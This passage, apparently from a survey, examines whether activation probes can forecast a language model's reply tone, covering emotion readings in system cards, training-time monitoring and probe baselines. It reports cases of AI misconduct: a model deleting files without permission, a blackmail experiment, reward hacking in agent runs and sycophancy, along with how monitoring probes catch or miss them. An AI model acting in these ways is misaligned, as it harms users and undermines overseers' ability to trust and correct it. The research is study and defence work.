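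These checks cover only claims about the text. Nobody can compare a claim about a model's hidden beliefs with the beliefs themselves, and the verbalizer might be adding its own inferences. Tone is easier to check. If a description predicts a gentle reply, a reader can compare it with the actual reply. The Opus 4.6 case studies are mainly about languages, answers, rhymes and suspicions, so they don't show how well the descriptions would predict tone.

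### Emotion probes in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of how it tested the model, includes emotion readings from the last token before the reply. Anthropic made the vectors for these readings with the same story-based method it used for Sonnet 4.5. It cites the Sonnet 4.5 study as showing that readings at this token predict the emotional content of the reply, although the direct evidence in that study came from eight prompts.

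The testers wrote 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, such as how it feels about the conversation ending. They subtracted a baseline, measured on simple factual questions, from each reading, which should remove the constant offsets that Hollowell found in Gemma. They then averaged the readings for related emotions into six clusters (sadness, tranquillity, urgency, joy, anger and fear) and compared the results with readings for messages from mildly distressed users.

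Most earlier Claude models had similar readings for questions about themselves and for messages from distressed users, with more sadness and less joy than for factual questions. Mythos Preview's sadness reading was clearly lower for questions about itself than for distressed users. Anthropic concluded that the model represents its circumstances less negatively than its predecessors did, but warned against treating the readings as evidence for or against subjective experience.

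For 90 of the questions, the testers also wrote versions with a more positive framing. These lowered the sadness readings and raised the joy readings just before the reply, but the changes were several times smaller than the difference between questions about the model and messages from distressed users. In one pair, the positive wording raised the valence readings while the model processed the question, but the readings at the Assistant token were similar for both versions. Both replies opened positively, but later the reply to the original version had slightly lower valence readings than the reply to the positive one. The readings before the reply therefore matched the openings but did not predict this later difference.

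Anthropic also had a language model rate the emotions expressed in the answers to the 450 questions, and compared these ratings with the internal readings. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment had no such independent check. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, and the highest corresponds to only about 21% of the variation. The readings seem to have been taken from the answers themselves, so a forecast made before the reply would probably not correlate more strongly. However, all the questions concerned one subject, and a wider range of replies might give higher correlations.

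Some of the disagreement came from answers that described an emotion without expressing it. In one, the model wrote of "something that functions like resistance" and said this was not exactly distress. The rater gave the answer 1.2 out of 10 for the emotion, while the depression reading was two standard deviations above its average. The vectors can respond to an emotion that is only being discussed, whereas a reader judging tone would usually distinguish discussing an emotion from expressing it.

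A further test compared readings at the last token before the reply with how strongly the model preferred each of 3,600 tasks. In all four Claude models tested, arousal readings were higher for preferred tasks, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43. Valence correlated weakly and inconsistently with preference, from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic took these results as a sign of greater engagement, not necessarily of pleasure. When Mythos Preview chose tasks by how helpful it could be, the emotion most strongly correlated with its choices was "desperate", at 0.48. That reading probably reflects how urgently someone needed help more than how the reply would sound.

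Newer system cards also include readings of internal states. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. *Fable and Mythos model welfare* reports that probes detected more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, in Mythos 5 when a question was introduced as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team. An introductory sentence can therefore shift the readings, so a fair comparison between two models requires identical prompts.

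### Readings taken while the model works

Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged any in which an internal feature linked to deception, distress, cheating or a similar concept peaked in the top 1% of a reference set. A program based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as fiction, and staff reviewed the most worrying groups. These readings had more practical effect than the emotion readings, which played no part in the decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview.

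In one flagged transcript, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered emptying them. Anthropic says it fixed some training problems it found through this monitoring, and that signs of negative emotion helped it find badly framed tasks. It did not use the feature readings as a direct training signal.

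Developers can also track emotion readings as a task goes wrong. In one run, Mythos Preview was asked a simple question, but its command tool returned no output, and it tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, the "desperate" reading rose gradually, and the "sorry" reading rose at the end as the model drafted its apology. The activation at the end of the prompt would have been the same if the tool had worked.

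In earlier versions of Mythos Preview, readings for pleasant emotions rose before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering the model towards those emotions made such actions more likely, and steering it towards unpleasant ones made them less likely. This is nearly the reverse of the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5, where "desperate" was the warning sign. A developer would therefore need to find out separately which emotions go with each kind of misbehaviour.

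*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes for monitoring agents as they work. Reward hacking means earning a task's reward without doing what was wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire found a difference-of-means direction for reward hacking using simple artificial code examples. The direction also responds strongly to ordinary text about gaming a measure, such as a passage on computers that manufacturers design to do well on speed tests, so it seems to represent more than a pattern in code.

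Across three open models and three sets of tasks for agents, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Many of these cases, such as reasoning about hidden tests or copying a remembered solution, were much milder than breaking into a computer. The probes caught some cases that a language model monitoring the agents' written reasoning had missed, and they worked on data unlike their training examples. An operator could use them to pause a run while the agent is cheating, or to identify impossible tasks that encourage cheating.

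The value of an alarm depends on how often it is false and how common the problem is. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* gives figures for a different target, conversations in which a lot is at stake. The best kinds of probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 and needed about a millionth of the computation of comparable language-model monitors. But when the probes were set to raise false alarms in only 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught about 43% of the high-stakes ones. A prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught about 55%. A probe with the same error rates would give these results for 10,000 cases:

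| How common the target is | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 43 | 99 | 30% |
| 50% of cases | 2,150 | 50 | 98% |

Nearly all the alarms from such a probe would be correct at the rates of reward hacking that Goodfire measured, but most would be false if the probe were used to detect something rare, such as a hostile reply from a usually polite chatbot.

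*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* reports that token-by-token signals of reward hacking often appear early in a model's reasoning and persist, although the timing differs between models. Early signals could give an operator time to step in before the model finishes.

Sometimes the text alone is enough to detect bad behaviour. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which a small Qwen model practised arithmetic with a faulty answer checker. The probes detected its cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of its output. The model learned only obvious tricks, so the experiment does not show whether probes would help with subtler ones.

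Anthropic also relied on text to assess tone in actual use. It had language models classify the emotions that Mythos Preview expressed in internal and external use, and found negative emotions in 1% to 2% of cases, almost always when Mythos Preview was failing at a task.

### Who can take a reading

All these methods except the text checks require access to the model's activations. A developer has this access for its own models, as does anyone who downloads and runs an open model. An ordinary customer of a closed model receives only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few possible next tokens. Even the outside assessors of Mythos Preview's welfare, Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist, worked mainly from conversations with it.

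Anyone can access an open model's activations, but training an autoencoder to describe them still takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end AI chips, and raised the share of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. They have released their training code and trained autoencoders for several open models. Neuronpedia hosts an interface for these autoencoders, so people can read descriptions of activations without training anything. Using a difference-of-means vector takes much less compute.

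Companies also apply probes to their customers' conversations. Google, for example, uses them to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. No major provider appears to show customers a prediction of a reply's tone before the model writes it. The MIT team's experimental displays used small open Llama models.

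## Whether a forecast reflects the model or only the prompt

A tone forecast can be right most of the time without giving users any information they couldn't have guessed from the prompt. Sad messages usually get gentle replies, so a probe that detects sadness in the prompt will seem to predict gentleness, even if it measures nothing about how the model prepares its reply.

Everything in the activations at the end of a prompt comes from the prompt and the model's weights. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, therefore argues that researchers should ask how the model organises the information in the prompt and whether it uses that information, rather than look for information that the text lacks. A user simply wants to know whether the activations predict the reply's tone better than the prompt's wording does.

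### Word counts and other models as rivals

The baseline for a probe that needs the least compute is a classifier that counts the words in a prompt and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere (TF-IDF). In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.2 3B, using people's short descriptions of emotional situations. The probe picked the right emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time, and the word-count classifier 54.6%. Guessing would give 10%, so word counts alone achieved about five sixths of the probe's improvement over guessing.

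Like Zhang and Zhong, Bollepally and colleagues found that the user's emotion often does not carry over to the reply. They had the model answer 200 messages and measured how closely each message and reply matched the direction for the user's emotion. The average cosine similarity was 0.239 for messages and 0.125 for replies. The drop was largest for furious and angry users, but replies to grateful users matched gratitude more closely than the users' messages did. The model had instructions to act as a medical assistant, which may have made its replies calmer than usual.

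The evidence is mixed for sycophancy, the persona trait on which probes and text baselines have been compared most directly. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that probes at the end of the prompt predicted whether a reasoning model would give in to the user with 55% to 68% accuracy, close to chance. Accuracy rose by 8 to 18 percentage points by the end of a key sentence in the model's reasoning. Probes outperformed text baselines by 15.2% at estimating how strongly an 8-billion-parameter Llama model favoured the correct answer over the wrong one, but text baselines outperformed probes by 8.7% for another model, Falcon-H1R.

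*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a model's decision to intervene or stay silent. Probes predicted the decision only modestly better than word counts before the model reasoned, and substantially better afterwards. As with correctness, part of the outcome seems to depend on the reasoning.

How much a probe appears to add depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. The probe in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicts how sensitive a model is to shortcuts in physics problems, had an AUROC 0.11 higher than word counts did. But it was only 0.033 higher than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Adding activations to a combination of all the other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for this gain just included zero.

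A much stronger baseline uses the activations of a different language model that processes the same prompt. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from either its own activations or those of another model of similar size. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations had no general advantage. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting questions that are hard for any model.

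The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none in mathematics. The factual result suggests that the activations hold some information about what that model remembers. It probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because the two models always have opposite results on these questions, so any information in the other model's activations about its own success leads the probe to the wrong prediction.

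*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) reports a similar result for replies in general, using networks trained to predict the average activation over a whole reply from the activations on the prompt. Predictions for Qwen3.5 9B had an R-squared of 0.856 when based on its own activations and 0.806 when based on those of an older model, Qwen2.5 7B. Another model's activations therefore contain most of the information that makes these predictions possible. Users of a closed chatbot might be able to forecast its replies nearly as well by running an open model themselves. The result also means that a successful forecast is weak evidence about the inner workings of the model that replies.

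### Prompts that separate the user's tone from the reply's

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude eight prompts in which the user's mood differs from the fitting tone for a reply. The results show that a reading of Claude's activations does more than copy the user's mood. They do not rule out that a classifier using only the prompt's text could predict the tone as well, because it could learn that the words "chest pains" usually lead to a worried reply.

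A stricter test keeps the user's message the same and changes something else. Suppose a user writes "I lost my job today" to two chatbots, one with a system prompt that asks for comfort and the other with one that asks for blunt advice. A classifier that receives only the user's message must make the same prediction for both, so it will be right about only one of them. Sion proves this 50% limit for balanced pairs in general. A probe that exceeds 50% must be using more than the message, but it could still be detecting the word "comfort" in the system prompt, so a fair text baseline would need to include that prompt.

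Sion's own experiment shows how easily a probe can infer its answer from other information. Sion tested whether a model that chooses one path through a simple symbolic world also represents the paths it rejects. The probe scored 0.020, far below the 0.195 of a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. In a later version of the test, the rejected path could be worked out by elimination from the chosen one. After Sion controlled for this, accuracy was 52.1%, not distinguishable from chance. A tone probe can take a similar shortcut by detecting grief and predicting condolences, because it learned from its training examples that grieving users get them.

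Researchers can also compare readings from different places in the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, activations at the colon just before a multiple-choice answer accounted for 39% of the variation in Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence. Activations at the end of the question, before the answer options, accounted for almost none. So the question alone does not explain the reading, but the wording of the options might.

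### Several replies to one prompt

When a model writes several replies to the same prompt, the user's mood, the topic and the difficulty stay the same, so they can't explain differences in tone between the replies. But the activations before each reply are also the same, so researchers can't use them to predict which replies will be warm and which will be curt. This test therefore works only on activations recorded after the model has started writing.

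*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied it to correctness. A looped model runs its stack of layers several times for each token. The one in this study, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs 48 layers four times. Kirin gave it logic puzzles that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and sampled four answers to each. The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point, but the model had already begun its reply.

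Across all the puzzles, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-count classifier given the same text. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.032 to 0.206, so overall the activations added some predictive information beyond the word counts.

The comparison within puzzles was less favourable to the probe. Kirin removed 15 answers that had stated a conclusion in a format the filter missed, then paired right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher 65.5% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the word-count classifier. The interval for this gain, from −3.5 to 12.4 percentage points, includes zero. Much of the probe's overall lead may therefore have come from recognising hard puzzles.

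Kirin published the study in July 2026 and rewrote it in November, adding 1,164 harder puzzles. On these, a baseline that combined the model's token probabilities with facts about the puzzle, such as the number of proof steps, scored 0.681, and the activations alone scored 0.683. Using the baseline and activations together gave 0.734, but the interval for the improvement again included zero.

Among the harder puzzles, the probe chose the right answer in 74% of 73 pairs, so the activations contain information about more than difficulty. But the word-count classifier did so in 75%. Both seem to have detected how quickly an answer reached its conclusion. The wrong answer got there sooner in most pairs, and the probe was right in 76% of those pairs, compared with 52% of the others.

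A forecast made before the reply can use only the activation at the end of the prompt. Adding that activation to the facts about the puzzle raised the AUROC by just 0.026, and the true gain could be zero. All these positive results come from one small model and one kind of puzzle. When Kirin repeated the within-question test on school mathematics, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing.

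Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for tone. A display that updated after the first sentence of a reply might distinguish a warm reply from a curt one to the same message, but by then the user could judge the tone by reading that sentence.

### The ceiling set by random sampling

Suppose a model replies warmly to a prompt 70% of the time and curtly 30% of the time. Its activations before it replies are the same each time, so no probe can do better than always predicting "warm", which is right 70% of the time.

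If a prompt gets a warm reply with probability p, the highest possible accuracy in forecasting its tone is the larger of p and 1 − p. For a set of prompts, the highest possible accuracy is the average of these values. If half the prompts get a warm reply 95% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, the maximum is 77.5%, so an accuracy of 75% is close to the maximum. The same 75% would be mediocre if each prompt got the same tone every time it was run, because the maximum would then be 100%.

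Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues mention this limit in a footnote to their work on correctness. It did not affect their results or those of Dong and colleagues, because both groups used greedy decoding. Accuracies from such experiments may therefore be higher than those in ordinary use.

A probe can get around part of the problem by reporting odds. The Brier score grades such forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a warm reply counts as 1 and a curt one as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for the prompt above would score

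0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If 70% of replies are warm, always forecasting a 70% chance of "warm" gives the best Brier score, 0.21 (lower is better). Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Always forecasting 100% would score 0.30, although both the 70% and 100% forecasts make "warm" the likelier tone.

No published study appears to have measured how much tone varies by chance, but *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports figures for usefulness. Nine models answered 497 prompts five times each. Differences between replies by the same model to the same prompt made up 25% of the variation in judged usefulness. The prompt accounted for another 44%, how well a particular model suited a particular prompt for 24%, and the model's overall quality for 7%. For any one model, chance therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation, which would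 limit even a perfect forecast to an R-squared of about 0.73. A prediction from the prompt alone reached 0.24, so random sampling was not the main limit on its accuracy in that study.

Researchers have already predicted a model's odds of answering correctly. Lugoloobi and colleagues had small Qwen mathematics models attempt each problem 50 times, then trained probes on the models' activations to predict the share of correct answers. The rank correlation between predicted and actual shares was 0.64 for the probes and 0.47 for word frequencies. Activations also gave better predictions for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, where the correlation was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.25 for word frequencies.

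He and Jiralerspong also forecast how much the replies to a prompt would differ. For Qwen3.5 9B, the better of their two methods ranked prompts by this spread with a correlation of 0.83, although it overestimated the average spread by about half. For Gemma 4 12B, the best correlation was only 0.37, and the estimated spread was more than twice the real one. They measured spread as differences between activations, so these results don't show directly whether a probe could distinguish a prompt that reliably gets warm replies from one that gets mixed replies.

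### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

A researcher usually builds a direction from short texts and then applies it to long conversations, new subjects and updated models. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for long conversations in Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer, and trained a linear probe on the activations at "Yes" or "No" to separate true answers from false ones.

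In one test, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. After a few exchanges, false answers scored higher than true ones on the "factuality" direction. An "ethics" direction flipped in the same way. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that would not flip.

That direction also flipped in longer conversations. In one, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, false answers to questions about chakras scored as more factual than true ones, while scores for basic science questions stayed about the same. Replaying a prepared script was enough to cause the flip, so the model did not have to write the conversation itself. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, so the researchers suspect that the change comes from the role the model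 is playing. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 changed somewhat less than the largest version, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

These flips are a bigger problem for a lie detector than for a forecast of the reply, because the model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero. A direction that follows what the model is now inclined to assert could still predict its next answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) offers some support for this. It fitted a probe on the first turn of a conversation and left it unchanged, and in Qwen2.5 7B the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept after the user spoke again.

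Lampinen and colleagues' steering results are more worrying for forecasts. They found a direction at the token before the answer that predicted whether the model would say yes. In an empty conversation, steering along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely, though after a conversation about consciousness it still made "yes" more likely. They tested only a few conversations and did not study tone, but a "warm" direction that works on opening messages still needs checking on later turns.

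Forecasts also get worse on new subjects, as the trivia-based correctness direction did on mathematical word problems. He and Jiralerspong trained their networks on ordinary chats and tested them on prompts that check whether a model follows instructions. The R-squared of their best-known nonlinear method fell from 0.87 to 0.68. For a linear map from the last prompt token, which is closer to the projections used for tone, it fell from 0.78 to 0.50.

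The evidence on retraining is thin. Kirin trained probes on Ouro-RLTT to rank finished answers by quality, then applied them unchanged to two earlier versions of the model. Their accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of that of probes trained on those versions. But in a test with only 16 questions, ranking probes did no better than guessing at picking out correct answers among the model's own samples, with an AUROC between 0.35 and 0.48. These results suggest that a direction can survive retraining and still fail at a slightly different task.

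### How often an alarm would be right

A company might use a tone forecast to warn users of a curt reply. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies are curt, and that a probe catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Curt | Not curt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged replies, about 30%, are curt. The probe classifies 895 replies correctly, but a program that never gave a warning would classify 950 correctly. The warning is still informative, because a flagged reply is about six times as likely to be curt as an average one.

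If the probe wrongly flagged 20% of the other replies in a new subject, it would raise 190 false alarms, and only 17% of its warnings would be correct. Correct and false warnings should also be counted for a text baseline. If word counts caught 35 of the curt replies with the same 95 false alarms, 27% of their warnings would be correct, and the activations would let the company catch five more curt replies per 1,000 replies.

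Some of the false alarms may be due to chance rather than errors by the probe. If each flagged prompt gets a curt reply 30% of the time, the probe has correctly identified the risky prompts. The warning "this reply may be curt (30%)" would then be accurate, while "this reply will be curt" would be wrong 70% of the time.
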